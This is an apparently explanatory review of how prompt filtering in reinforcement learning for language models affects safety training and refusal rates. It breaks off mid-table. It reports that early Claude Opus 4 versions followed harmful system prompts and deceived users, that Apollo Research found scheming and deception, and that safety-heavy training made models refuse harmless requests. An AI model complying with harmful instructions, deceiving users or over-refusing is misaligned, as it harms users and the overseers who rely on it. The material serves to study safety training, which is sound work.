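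For the phishing prompt, this would strengthen a refusal before any failure occurred, though the effect might be small. A token at which the model was evenly split between two options has an entropy of 0.69 and would get an advantage of about 0.07, compared with 0.35 for a refusal in a group with one failure. If the refusal opened with a stock phrase that the model was almost certain to use, the tokens in that phrase would get almost no advantage.

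Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models and compared RL-ZVP with GRPO, dynamic sampling and GRESO, which filters prompts based on streaks of unanimous groups. They ran each filter twice, once with as many rollouts as RL-ZVP and once with as many gradient steps, which took three to five times as many rollouts. The figures are average accuracies over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | 1.7B model, MATH | 8B model, DAPO-Math-17k |
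|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal rollouts | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, equal gradient steps | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| GRESO, equal rollouts | 29.6% | 35.9% |
| GRESO, equal gradient steps | 32.4% | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

RL-ZVP had the highest average for both models. Its largest gain over GRPO on a single benchmark was 8.61 points, for the 8B model on OlympiadBench. The filters did especially badly with the 8B model at equal rollouts, where GRESO finished 14 points below unfiltered GRPO. The GRESO paper, in contrast, reported savings. At the start of this run, the model solved fewer than 5% of the problems in a batch, so filtering left few mixed groups to train on.

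The 8B model's low starting pass rate also means that much of its gain may have come from failed prompts. Le and colleagues tested solved prompts (all-correct groups) and failed prompts (all-wrong groups) separately only for the 1.7B model, on three of the benchmarks. GRPO averaged 46.8% there and full RL-ZVP 49.9%. Adding the signal from solved prompts alone gave 47.8%, about one point above GRPO, and adding the signal from failed prompts alone gave 47.3%. The results also depended on the method's settings. Replacing the entropy scaling with a flat reward or penalty removed nearly all the benefit, and raising α to 0.3 took the average about a point below GRPO's.

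RL-ZVP's gains were smaller in later comparisons. Qin and colleagues tested it with an 8B model on eight image-and-text benchmarks, where it averaged 61.9% and GRPO averaged 60.3%. In *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which used models of 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, RL-ZVP added only 0.1 to 0.3 points to a version of GRPO that also replays earlier prompts. Entropy also may not be the best guide to which tokens should get credit. When *Beyond Entropy* (2026) trained models only on unanimous groups, a method that estimates each token's correctness beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average.

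*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) changes the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the responses are, instead of the advantage formula. Its method, ERPO, uses each prompt's history to adjust the temperature so that a prompt with unanimous groups may produce mixed ones again. ERPO improved average accuracy on several mathematics benchmarks.

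These experiments show that unanimous groups can help a model learn, but they do not show that solved prompts hold behavior in place. Le and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and did not track whether individual solved prompts stayed solved. They also tested only tasks where a program can check whether an answer is right or wrong. They leave to future work graded or ambiguous feedback, which judgments about refusals often involve. Both RL-ZVP and ERPO need fresh responses to the solved prompt, so neither can be used on prompts that a predictive filter skips.

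## The view that filtering changes what the model is trained for

A filter changes how much each kind of request counts in training, as well as how much computation a run takes. If it skips safety prompts more often than mathematics prompts, the updates shift toward mathematics, even if the model does not forget any particular refusal. The objection is that the model then learns from a different mix of tasks than the one its developers assembled.

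### The effective training distribution

Let d(x) be the share of prompt x in the original pool and w(x) its inclusion probability, the chance that the filter lets it into a batch. If the pipeline keeps drawing prompts until the batch is full, the prompt's share of the training data becomes

d(x) × w(x) / Z

where Z is the average inclusion probability over the whole pool. Dividing by Z makes the new shares add up to one. The formula also works for a category, with w as the category's average. A category therefore loses ground only if the filter includes it less often than the pool as a whole. A filter that skipped 90% of every category would leave the balance unchanged.

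Suppose the pool holds 9,000 mathematics prompts and 1,000 safety prompts, and the filter includes the mathematics prompts half the time and the safety prompts 15% of the time. One pass through the pool then yields about 4,500 mathematics prompts and 150 safety prompts. The safety share falls from 10% to 150/4,650, or 3.2%, so a batch of 256 would contain about 8 safety prompts instead of 26. The filter doesn't have to be extreme to produce a gap this large. Under GRESO's streak rule with a base probability of 0.5, three unanimous groups in a row would bring a prompt's chance of inclusion below 15%.

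Training for longer would restore the number of safety prompts but not their share of the training prompts. The model would need about 3.1 times as many steps to train on as many safety prompts as before, and by then it would have trained on 3.3 times as many mathematics prompts.

The balance can also shift within the safety category. If half of the safety prompts are plainly worded requests, each with a 2% chance of being included, and the other half are role-play scenarios, each with a 28% chance, the category's average is still 15%. But training includes 14 role-play scenarios for every plain request, even though the pool had equal numbers of both.

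### GRPO's own weighting

Even without a filter, GRPO gives some prompts more influence than others. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, work out these weights for rewards that are either 0 or 1. Let g₁ be the average log-probability gradient of the correct responses in a group, and g₀ the same average for the incorrect ones. The prompt then contributes

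√(p(1 − p)) × (g₁ − g₀)

to the update, where p is the fraction of correct responses in the group. The weight is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, so easy prompts count for less.

*CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that agrees with this one, though it seems to contradict it. For very large groups, the paper writes GRPO's contribution as 1/√(p(1 − p)) times the gradient of the pass rate, and describes it as emphasizing very easy and very hard prompts. The gradient of the pass rate is itself p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages, so the product is √(p(1 − p)) times that difference. GRPO therefore only partly makes up for the small pass-rate gradients on those prompts.

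With groups of eight, easy prompts lose even more weight, because most of their groups are unanimous. Averaged over all possible groups, the weight is about 0.46 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 0.05 at 0.98. The table applies these weights to the pool of 10,000 prompts, under the assumption that every mathematics prompt has a pass rate of 0.5, every safety prompt 0.98, and the gradient differences are the same size.

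| Filter | Safety share of sampled prompts | Safety share of GRPO's total weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.2% |
| Post-rollout | 10% | 1.2% |
| Predictive | 3.2% | 0.4% |

Most of the reduction here comes from GRPO. This partly supports the case for predictive filters, since unfiltered training would also put little weight on these prompts. But the weight GRPO gives a prompt depends on the model's current behavior. If the pass rate on the safety prompts dropped to 0.8, their share of the weight would rise from 1.2% to 7.5% without a filter. If the predictive filter still used its old inclusion probabilities, the share would rise only from 0.4% to 2.4%.

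### How a sampling rule changes the objective

With uniform sampling and large groups, GRPO increases the sum of 2 arcsin √p over all prompts. *Prompts Live on an Arc* proves that a rule that selects prompts by pass rate replaces this sum with another one. Let ψ = arcsin √p, which runs from 0 for a prompt the model always fails to π/2 for one it always solves. Each prompt then adds the following to the objective:

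F(ψ) = 2 ∫ w(u) ω(u) du, from u = 0 to u = ψ

Here w(u) is the probability that the filter includes a prompt at position u. The factor ω(u), which corrects for group size, is close to 1 for intermediate pass rates and falls to zero at the extremes. If the filter never selects prompts in some range of pass rates, w is zero and F is flat over that range, so improvement within it does not raise the objective.

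DEPO, for instance, keeps only prompts with a predicted pass rate between 0.2 and 0.8. Under uniform sampling with large groups, about 30% of the total credit for raising a prompt's pass rate from 0 to 1 comes from the part of the increase above 0.8. If DEPO's forecasts were exact, its objective would include none of that credit. A model that refused the phishing request 80% of the time would then score as well under that objective as a model that always refused.

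By the same theorem, post-rollout filtering does not change what the model is trained for. Dynamic sampling draws prompts uniformly and discards only groups whose reward gradient is zero, so the expected update is larger but points in the same direction. In the example above, safety prompts would make up only 1.6% of the groups that pass the filter, but their share of GRPO's weight would stay at 1.2%. *Reinforce-Ada* is right that dynamic sampling narrows the batch to prompts of middling difficulty, but this doesn't change the direction of the reward gradient. The filter does still remove any KL term in the discarded groups.

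A predictive filter has no such guarantee, because it also skips some groups that would have been mixed. If it skipped only prompts certain to give unanimous groups, it would be as neutral as dynamic sampling. The objective changes because the filter skips prompts that the model still fails occasionally, such as the phishing request at a pass rate of 0.98.

*Prompts Live on an Arc* acknowledges that its account treats each prompt's gradient as separate and ignores transfer between prompts. A safety share of 3.2% therefore doesn't imply that the model learns a third as much about safety.

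### When the balance between prompts matters

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*, warn that dynamic sampling and filtering rules "cannot be interpreted only as efficiency tricks". They study how to replace reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on stored responses. They sample responses from the reference model and weight each one in proportion to exp(r/β), where r is its reward and β is the strength of the KL penalty. They prove that this training has the same target model as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, provided that the responses come from the reference model. If a rule changes which responses enter the data and the weights don't correct for it, the target model changes.

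Suppose the reference model answers a prompt correctly half the time, and β is 1. The best model under the KL-regularized objective then answers correctly about 73% of the time, because the penalty holds it near the reference. If a filter keeps only the correct responses, supervised training on them pushes the model toward 100% accuracy.

That theorem concerns which responses to a given prompt enter the data, while a predictive filter chooses the prompts. Shu and colleagues make a weaker claim about choosing prompts. They say that multiplying all the weights for one prompt by the same positive number doesn't change the ideal distribution of responses to that prompt, but does change how strongly the prompt counts when one model has to fit all the prompts.

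The argument that filtering changes the goal has a weakness. If a model could learn each prompt separately, the balance between prompts would affect only the speed of training. Any weighted average of pass rates with positive weights is highest when every pass rate is 1, whether safety prompts make up 10% of the weight or 0.4%. The balance affects the final model when raising the pass rate on one prompt lowers it on another, or when training stops before the model has learned everything in the pool. It also matters when a prompt's inclusion probability reaches zero, because that prompt then no longer counts toward the objective. How much the shift matters therefore depends partly on how much prompts interfere with one another, and gradient measurements of this interference conflict.

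Sun and colleagues defend a broader version of the claim. In most reinforcement learning, the environment largely determines which situations the learner meets. In RLVR, developers can choose them directly by deciding which prompts to sample and how heavily to weight each one. They call this "context distribution control" and use the same formula for the effective distribution, with a general weight in place of the inclusion probability. They also argue that the best weighting depends on what the developers want to improve and their attitude to risk. By this reasoning, a filter tuned to raise average mathematics scores reflects a judgment about which failures matter, even if its developers chose it only to save time.

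### The shift as a deliberate curriculum

Many developers of these methods accept that the methods change the training distribution and say that this is the purpose. A curriculum presents tasks in an order, or with an emphasis, that helps the learner. The proportions of a prompt pool may reflect little more than which data were available, so the original balance isn't necessarily the right one. According to Heckel and colleagues, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used such a curriculum to train Kimi K1.5, a large reasoning model, by weighting prompts by 1 − p during sampling, where p is the pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.98 then has one twenty-fifth the weight of a prompt at 0.5.

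*Prompts Live on an Arc* tests a more elaborate curriculum called ARCUS, which tracks an estimate of ψ for every prompt and samples prompts near a target more often. The target starts at a pass rate of 0.5 and moves toward harder prompts for as long as the predicted share of mixed groups stays close to its maximum. With groups of eight, the target settles near 0.29. The objective is then roughly the number of prompts that the model solves more than 29% of the time, with a gradual transition around that threshold.

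On six mathematics benchmarks and three models, ARCUS raised average accuracy by 2.8 to 2.9 points over GRPO with uniform sampling. It beat dynamic sampling by 1.1 to 1.2 points while generating 48% to 57% fewer rollouts. The gains were larger on hard problems. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose by 4.2 points on the 2024 AIME problems and by 1.4 points on MATH500, which is much easier. On MATH500, dynamic sampling beat ARCUS by 0.1 to 0.2 points for all three models. The paper describes this as expected because ARCUS devotes its budget to problems the model can't yet solve reliably. ARCUS still beat uniform sampling on MATH500, so the emphasis on hard problems didn't lower accuracy there.

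The same mathematics gives a different curriculum if the goal is reliability. If developers want k independent responses to the same prompt to all be correct, the objective is most sensitive, on the ψ scale, at a pass rate of 1 − 1/(2k), which is 0.94 for k = 8 and 0.99 for k = 50. Developers who want the model to refuse fifty phishing requests out of fifty should therefore concentrate on prompts that it already refuses about 99% of the time. Most predictive filters would rank such prompts near the bottom. These prompts also take a lot of compute to train on, since only about 8% of groups of eight responses would contain a failure. *Prompts Live on an Arc* acknowledges that practitioners who put reliability first may prefer another target, but its pacing rule moves toward harder prompts.

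Heckel and colleagues change the weights but not the sampling. They compare GRPO with five other schemes, including RLOO, an established method that compares each reward with the average of the others in the group. The table gives the weight each scheme puts on the difference between correct and incorrect gradients in large groups.

| Scheme | Pass rate 0.1 | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.98 | Weight at 0.98 relative to 0.5 |
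|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 28% |
| RLOO | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 8% |
| Uniform-R | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Plateau-R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Sqrt-R | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.14 | 20% |
| Linear-R | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 4% |

The last three are asymmetric, meaning they favor hard prompts over easy ones. Unlike GRPO, they also learn from groups in which every response failed, but they still ignore groups in which every response succeeded.

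The advantage of asymmetric weights depended on how capable the model was at the start. Heckel and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter base model on arithmetic puzzles that it initially solved about 2.5% of the time. The asymmetric schemes reached about 80% accuracy, and the other three reached about 74%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a larger base model also did slightly better with Plateau-R than with GRPO. But for two models that had already learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning, all the schemes reached about the same average accuracy. Heckel and colleagues suggest that these models had few very hard prompts left for the extra weight to help with. A model that already refuses most harmful requests is closer to these fine-tuned models than to the base models.

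The results also suggest, though only from small experiments on mathematics, that a curriculum can favor hard prompts without neglecting easy ones. Plateau-R gives prompts above a pass rate of 0.5 the same weight as GRPO does, and it gained as much on the arithmetic puzzles as Linear-R, which nearly ignores easy prompts. Much of the benefit came from groups in which every response failed. When Heckel and colleagues set the weight of those groups to zero in Plateau-R, performance fell but stayed above GRPO's. Uniform-R gives easy prompts far more weight than GRPO does, and it finished at about the same accuracy.

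Sun and colleagues also favor prompts on which the model does badly, but they judge a prompt by its rank among recent pass rates. They argue that a weight computed from the pass rate alone barely distinguishes between prompts once most of them are nearly solved, although some could still improve. Their method, also called CurveRL, multiplies the pass-rate gradient by

density of recent pass rates at p / share of recent pass rates at or below p

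A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with CurveRL averaged 17.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with one attempt per problem, compared with 16.1% for GRPO. With 64 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer was 39.9%, compared with 32.6% for GRPO. Ranking could help separate a safety prompt with seven refusals out of eight from one with six, but it has no effect on a prompt with eight, because CurveRL skips unanimous groups and leaves them out of its record of recent pass rates.

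### Evidence on lost coverage

Average accuracy is weak evidence about coverage, because it can rise while one category gets worse. Suppose mathematics makes up 90% of a test and safety 10%. If accuracy on mathematics rises from 60% to 63% and accuracy on safety falls from 99% to 79%, the overall score still rises from 63.9% to 64.6%. The benchmark averages for ARCUS, CurveRL and asymmetric weighting come from mathematics alone, so they can't show a loss in safety accuracy.

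The older work on image classification leaves the same gap. Toneva and colleagues found that removing many never-forgotten images barely lowered a network's overall accuracy, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether performance fell on particular classes. The comparison with language models is also loose, because even an easy image gives a supervised network some gradient, while a group of responses that all get the same reward gives GRPO no reward gradient.

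The best evidence that dropping prompts can improve a conversational model comes from Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*. They started with about 190,000 first messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each message, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 64 responses, and a separate model scored them. The best and worst responses formed a pair for preference training, which teaches a model to favor one response over the other. Their method, RIP, then kept a prompt according to three measurements:

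- the score of the worst response, which had to be high enough
- the length of the worst response, which had to be long enough
- the gap in score between the best and worst responses, which had to be small enough

Compared with training on the unfiltered prompts, RIP raised the model's results by 9.4% on AlpacaEval2, 8.7% on Arena-Hard and 9.9% on WildBench, three tests of how well a model answers open-ended requests. So a smaller, less representative set of prompts can produce a better model, at least by these measures.

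Unlike a predictive filter, however, RIP scores the responses before deciding which prompts to drop, as a post-rollout filter does. Its third rule is also nearly the opposite of a GRPO filter's. Yu and colleagues take widely varying responses as a sign that a prompt is unclear, so RIP removes the prompts with the largest reward gaps, whereas a GRPO filter keeps prompts whose responses differ in reward. RIP's success is therefore evidence for removing bad prompts, but it provides little evidence about removing mastered ones.

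RIP also changed the mix of requests. Yu and colleagues used GPT-4 to analyze the filter's effect and found that it removed unsafe prompts, noisy, low-quality and ambiguous prompts, and pairs with the wrong response marked as better. The length rule poses a particular risk to refusals. If a model always uses two sentences to decline a request for a phishing email, even its worst response is short, so the prompt can fail the rule even though every response was what the developers wanted. AlpacaEval2, Arena-Hard and WildBench mainly reward helpful answers, so a model could improve on all three while becoming less reliable at refusing.

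Of the predictive filters, GPS is the most directly designed to protect coverage, because it includes a diversity term. MoPPS scores each prompt separately, so a batch can fill with near-duplicates. Qu and colleagues designed GPS to build the batch one prompt at a time, with an adjustable weight that sets how much diversity matters relative to difficulty.

GPS differs from uniform and dynamic sampling in both its difficulty predictor and its diversity term, so these comparisons can't show that diversity caused the gain in accuracy. In the mixed pool of 10,000 prompts, a diversity term would probably help safety prompts, because their text is so different from that of algebra problems. But a few harmful requests might be enough to make the batch diverse, and the term has no quota for fraud, weapons or harmless questions that sound alarming. It could raise the overall share of safety prompts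 and still leave some of these categories almost empty.

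## The view that safety prompts should be exempt from the filter

The argument for exempting safety prompts is that some corrections matter more than others, while a filter that ranks prompts by their expected training signal values all corrections equally. A well-trained model rarely gives an unsafe answer, but a single one can help someone defraud thousands of people or build a weapon. A safety prompt is therefore valuable mainly for the occasional failure it reveals, and a forecast based on the prompt's average result gives that failure very little weight.

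A phishing prompt with a pass rate of 0.98 yields a mixed group about one-seventh as often as an algebra problem with a pass rate of 0.5, so most filters will rank the algebra problem higher. If developers think correcting an unsafe answer is more than about seven times as valuable as correcting an algebra mistake, they should prefer the phishing prompt.

### How many failures a filter discards

Suppose a pool contains 1,000 safety prompts, each with a pass rate of 0.98, and the model answers each one eight times. One pass through the pool produces 8,000 responses, about 160 of them failures. A filter that skips 95% of the prompts at random leaves 50 prompts, 400 responses and about 8 failures. If the prompts evenly cover 20 kinds of harm, each kind gets about 20 of the remaining responses per pass, and there is a two-in-three chance that none of them is a failure, which leaves training nothing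 to correct in that category.

A pass rate of 0.98 is realistic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that Opus 4 responded harmlessly to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke the company's rules and wrongly refused 0.07% of permitted requests about sensitive subjects. At that refusal rate, 8,000 responses to harmless prompts would contain five or six wrong refusals. If a filter skipped 95% of the prompts, the chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal would be about one in four.

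The 160-to-8 example is pessimistic because it spreads the failures evenly and has the filter skip prompts without regard to which ones the model fails. All 160 failures could instead come from 100 prompts with a pass rate of 0.8, with none from the other 900. About 83% of the groups from those 100 prompts would be mixed, so a filter that tracks each prompt could identify most of them and keep most of the failures with about a tenth of the rollouts. Anthropic found that the remaining harmful responses generally came from requests whose harmful intent was subtle, which suggests that real failures cluster in certain prompts. The argument for exemption is strongest when failures are spread thinly over many prompts that the model appears to have mastered.

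### Harmful prompts need harmless ones beside them

Exempting only harmful prompts could teach a model to refuse too much. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reason about a request before responding. They first used brief supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then GRPO with groups of eight. In early runs on harmful prompts alone, the reward saturated quickly and responses became much shorter. A stock refusal earned full reward on every prompt, so the reward did not encourage reasoning about the request. The model also began to refuse harmless and ambiguous requests.

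Kim and colleagues therefore mixed in ordinary instructions, along with harmless requests that sound harmful. They varied the share of harmful prompts in the 2,000-prompt training set from 10% to 90%. A larger share made the model more resistant to attacks, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests and reason for less time. Adding the harmless requests that sound harmful reduced unnecessary refusals without making the model less safe.

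The balance between harmful and harmless prompts therefore matters, and a filter can upset it by dropping too many of either. If the reward is pass or fail, a harmful request that the model always refuses and a harmless question that it always answers both produce unanimous groups. Suppose a pool starts with 1,000 of each, and the filter keeps half of the harmful prompts but only 5% of the harmless ones. The model then trains on 500 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, so the mixture is 91% harmful, about the same share as in the most refusal-prone mixture that Kim and colleagues tested.

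Their own reward would tilt the mixture the other way. For harmful prompts, a moderation tool scores each answer from 0 to 1 on several kinds of harm, and the reward is

1, if the highest harm score is below 0.1; otherwise 1 − the highest harm score

Eight correctly formatted refusals of a harmful prompt will usually all earn a reward of exactly 1. For harmless prompts, a separate model scores how well the answer completes the task, and exact ties are rare because the score can take any value between 0 and 1. A filter that removed tied groups would therefore discard many harmful prompts and almost no harmless ones. Kim and colleagues did not use such a filter, so their results show why the mixture of harmful and harmless prompts matters, but not how filtering would have changed it.

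### A fixed share for safety

Developers can also protect safety training by reserving part of the data mixture for it. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a quota for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection AI trained one version for coding and reasoning and another, the alignment teacher, for safety, accuracy and helpfulness, then combined the two. During the alignment teacher's reinforcement learning, safety tasks had a fixed weight of 5% in the mixture, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. If the weight is a share of tasks, about 42 of every 1,000 tasks were harmful requests and 8 were harmless requests from the safety set.

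The quota did not exempt safety tasks from filtering. Before reinforcement learning began, Reflection AI dropped the tasks that the model already handled reliably after supervised fine-tuning, to focus the run on unsolved cases. The trainer also discarded zero-variance groups. Safety kept its 5% share, but harder requests replaced those that the model already reliably refused or answered.

During this stage, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests rose by 8.3%, and its compliance rate on harmless ones fell by 10.5%. Both are relative changes on Reflection AI's own conversational test. In the next stage, distillation, the combined model wrote responses and learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each token. Its refusal rate on harmful requests then fell by 4.4%, and its compliance rate on harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

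Reflection AI also gives the released model's scores on this test. If each change is relative to the stage before, the earlier scores follow by calculation:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning (calculated) | about 86% | about 83% |
| After reinforcement learning (calculated) | about 93% | about 74% |
| After distillation (reported) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

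The quota controlled the amount of safety data but not what the model learned from it. Reflection AI saw the same pattern across its training iterations, so it was not limited to one run. Compliance fell even though training on ordinary conversations also penalized the alignment teacher for unwarranted refusals. One possible cause is the five-to-one ratio of harmful to harmless requests, which made the safety set 83% harmful. Kim and colleagues found that a larger harmful share produces more refusals. Omitting the harmless requests that the model already answered might also have contributed. Reflection AI reports no comparison run with a different ratio, a different quota or no filter, so the cause remains uncertain.

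Model size also changed the outcome. In early iterations, Reflection AI increased the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters but kept the training recipe and data, including the safety prompts, the same. Unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%.

Reflection AI also derives a formula for how quickly reinforcement learning changes a behavior. Let π be the share of rollouts that show the behavior, and L its log-odds. Then

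dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here κη is a constant for the speed of learning, and g is how much more reward the behavior earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations of the rewards within a group. If the reward depends only on whether the model refuses, g equals 1/√(π(1 − π)), and the speed of change is proportional to √(π(1 − π)), the weight that Heckel and colleagues derived for GRPO. This weight is small for mastered prompts, so filling the quota with them would give a weak signal, which helps explain why Reflection AI filled it with harder ones. But the formula leaves out the effect of training on other tasks, so it can't be used to predict whether the model will keep refusing the omitted prompts.

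The percentage of safety data also depends on whether developers count examples or tokens. In the alignment teacher's supervised fine-tuning, safety data made up 1.62% of the examples but only 0.18% of the tokens, because safety examples were much shorter than average. A quota based on example counts can therefore give safety a much smaller share of a loss that averages over tokens.

### The missing dataset in Claude Opus 4

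During the development of Claude Opus 4, a whole category of safety data was missing. Anthropic found that early versions of the model would often carry out clearly harmful instructions, but only when given a custom system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before a conversation starts. When the system prompt described it as a shopping assistant for the dark web, the model placed orders for fentanyl and stolen identity information in simulated environments. It also made extensive attempts to find weapons-grade nuclear material. In other tests, it advised on making explosives and methamphetamine, hacking into social media accounts, and attacking major infrastructure.

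Anthropic also tested system prompts that would make the model deceive its users. In a typical case, the model ran a medical advice app and had instructions to help sell sham treatments. Early versions almost always complied.

While investigating, Anthropic found that it had mistakenly left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. It restored the dataset during several rounds of changes to the model's training. The final model complied with the deceptive system prompts much less often, at the same rate as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic judged the wider problem largely fixed. The model very rarely carried out harmful instructions of this kind. When it did, the tester had usually also written a long opening to the model's response for it to continue.

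It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the restored data. Anthropic says it does not think the omission was the only cause, and that fixing the problem took several changes to its fine-tuning methods. It does not report a run in which restoring the dataset was the only change.

Apollo Research, an outside organization that tests models for deception, also found that the early version schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, even inside the company. Anthropic attributes these findings largely, but not entirely, to the model's readiness to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic has no results from the same tests on the final model, but it believes, based on similar scenarios, that the final model behaves roughly like other deployed models.

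Anthropic left the dataset out by accident, and no predictive filter was involved. The case is weak evidence about retained safety behavior, because the early versions may never have learned to resist harmful system prompts. It is better evidence about coverage. Anthropic describes the model as normally strongly averse to harmful uses, but the model complied when the harmful instructions came from the system prompt. Training on one kind of harmful request may not protect against another, so a filter that keeps many safety prompts could still leave a dangerous gap.

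Training with a filter might not close such a gap once it has opened. If a model complied with a harmful system prompt 99% of the time, about 92% of its groups of eight responses would contain no refusals. The filter could then skip the prompt as too hard, after earlier skipping it as too easy. With an exemption, training would keep sampling the prompt, but it could correct the model only once the model refused in at least one response.

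### How few safety examples may be enough

Exempting every safety prompt may be unnecessary if a small, well-chosen set works nearly as well. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested this in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset and added different numbers of safety examples. They gave the model 700 harmful prompts and used a reward model to score its responses from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm).

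One set of runs added randomly chosen safety examples. Another used what Pham and colleagues call behavior-aware sampling, which selects only refusals of harmful requests and spreads them evenly across categories of harm. The table gives the average harm scores.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread across categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 |
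| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 |

The 150 selected refusals halved the harm score, although they made up less than 1% of the training examples. Careful selection mattered less as the number of examples grew, and at 1,000 the two methods were almost equal. The abstract reports a 41% reduction in harm from 0.05% more data, but the matching result used 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

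Adding more safety data also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Pham and colleagues recommend small, targeted sets partly for this reason. A blanket exemption would instead keep every safety prompt in training, although also exempting harmless requests might limit these refusals.

These numbers do not transfer directly to GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning learns from all 150 written refusals in every pass, whereas 150 GRPO prompts with a pass rate of 0.98 would produce only about 22 mixed groups. The experiment also compares fine-tuning runs with and without safety data, so it measures how much the data helped, not how much safety the model had lost.

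### The cost of an exemption

Every exempt prompt uses computation the filter was meant to save. As the model gets better at refusing, it has to generate more responses to get each mixed group that can correct it, from about 54 at a pass rate of 0.98 to about 1,000 at 0.999.

Exempting safety prompts can still add little sampling in total if they are a small part of the pool. In the earlier example of a filtered pool of 10,000 prompts, exempting all 1,000 safety prompts would increase the number of sampled prompts from 4,650 to 5,500, or 18%. The increase in generated tokens could be smaller because refusals are often short. If responses to safety prompts were one-ninth as long as the rest, roughly the ratio in Beam's supervised fine-tuning data, the exemption would add only about 2% to the number of generated tokens. The increase would be larger for models that reason before refusing. For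 requests to write hate speech, the model trained by Kim and colleagues produced about 290 tokens of reasoning before an answer of 165 tokens. Developers could also exempt only a random fraction of the safety prompts, which would set a minimum probability of including each one.

Labeling may be a harder problem than computation. The exemption requires identifying which prompts are safety prompts, and safety datasets often lack the necessary categories. Pham and colleagues used one language model to label the kinds of harm and a separate classifier to distinguish refusals from answers. If a labeling system mainly misses requests with subtle harmful intent, the exemption will leave out the requests on which Claude Opus 4 was most likely to fail.

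A wrong label can also do more damage under an exemption. Suppose the system labels the question about killing a Python process as harmful, so training rewards refusal. If one response in a group of eight refuses, GRPO strongly reinforces that refusal. A filter would probably drop this prompt as long as the model kept answering it, but an exemption would keep it in every pass. Such errors occur in safety data. In one example from the collection Pham and colleagues used, the response to a request to research Kentucky's laws on store robberies is a lecture on why robbery is wrong.

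The right label can also depend on more than the user's message. For requests that use a trick to get around a model's refusals, Reflection AI gives its judge the underlying harmful request, and for multi-turn conversations it provides the earlier turns. In the sham medical app, a user might ask an innocent question about a treatment while the system prompt contains the instruction to deceive them. A system that labeled only the user's message would class this as an ordinary request for advice and not exempt it from the filter.

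## Do solved prompts get worse once they are left out?

Two papers from 2026 track prompts that a model has just answered with a perfect score, and both report that performance on them soon falls. Liao and colleagues checked one training step later, and Qin and colleagues checked over tens or hundreds of steps. Some of the fall could be the resampling effect, because prompts chosen for a perfect score can score lower when sampled again, even if the model has not changed.

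### Accuracy one step after a perfect score

Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-17K, about 17,000 math problems, with 128 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt. They followed the DAPO recipe but switched off its post-rollout filter. At each step, they recorded which prompts had all 16 responses correct. After the update, they sampled new responses to the same prompts from the updated model as a check, and did not train on them.

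Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. At the second measurement, average accuracy on them was about 95%, and it fluctuated most early in the run. Liao and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to updates from other prompts.

The share of mastered prompts kept rising throughout the run, which suggests that much of the five-point drop in a single step was not a lasting loss. If a real loss had continued at that rate, accuracy on a mastered prompt would have fallen to about 60% within ten steps.

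### How much of the drop is resampling

The size of the resampling effect depends on how many prompts in the pool the model solves often but not always. For instance, a prompt with a pass rate of 0.95 has a 44% chance of 16 correct responses out of 16.

Suppose that, before any measurement, every pass rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely (a uniform prior). After k correct responses out of k, the probability of each pass rate p is proportional to p^k, and the expected pass rate is

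(k + 1) / (k + 2)

For k = 16 this is 17/18, or 94.4%. Under this assumption, an unchanged model would score slightly below the 95% that Liao and colleagues observed, so their measurement would not be evidence of drift.

A real pool is unlikely to be uniform. If most prompts have pass rates very close to 1, few of the perfect scores are due to luck, and the second score should stay near 100%. The table gives the expected second score for an unchanged model in four hypothetical pools, and the real drop needed to bring that score down to 95%.

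| Pass rates in the pool | Expected second score, no change in the model | Real drop needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 94.4% | none |
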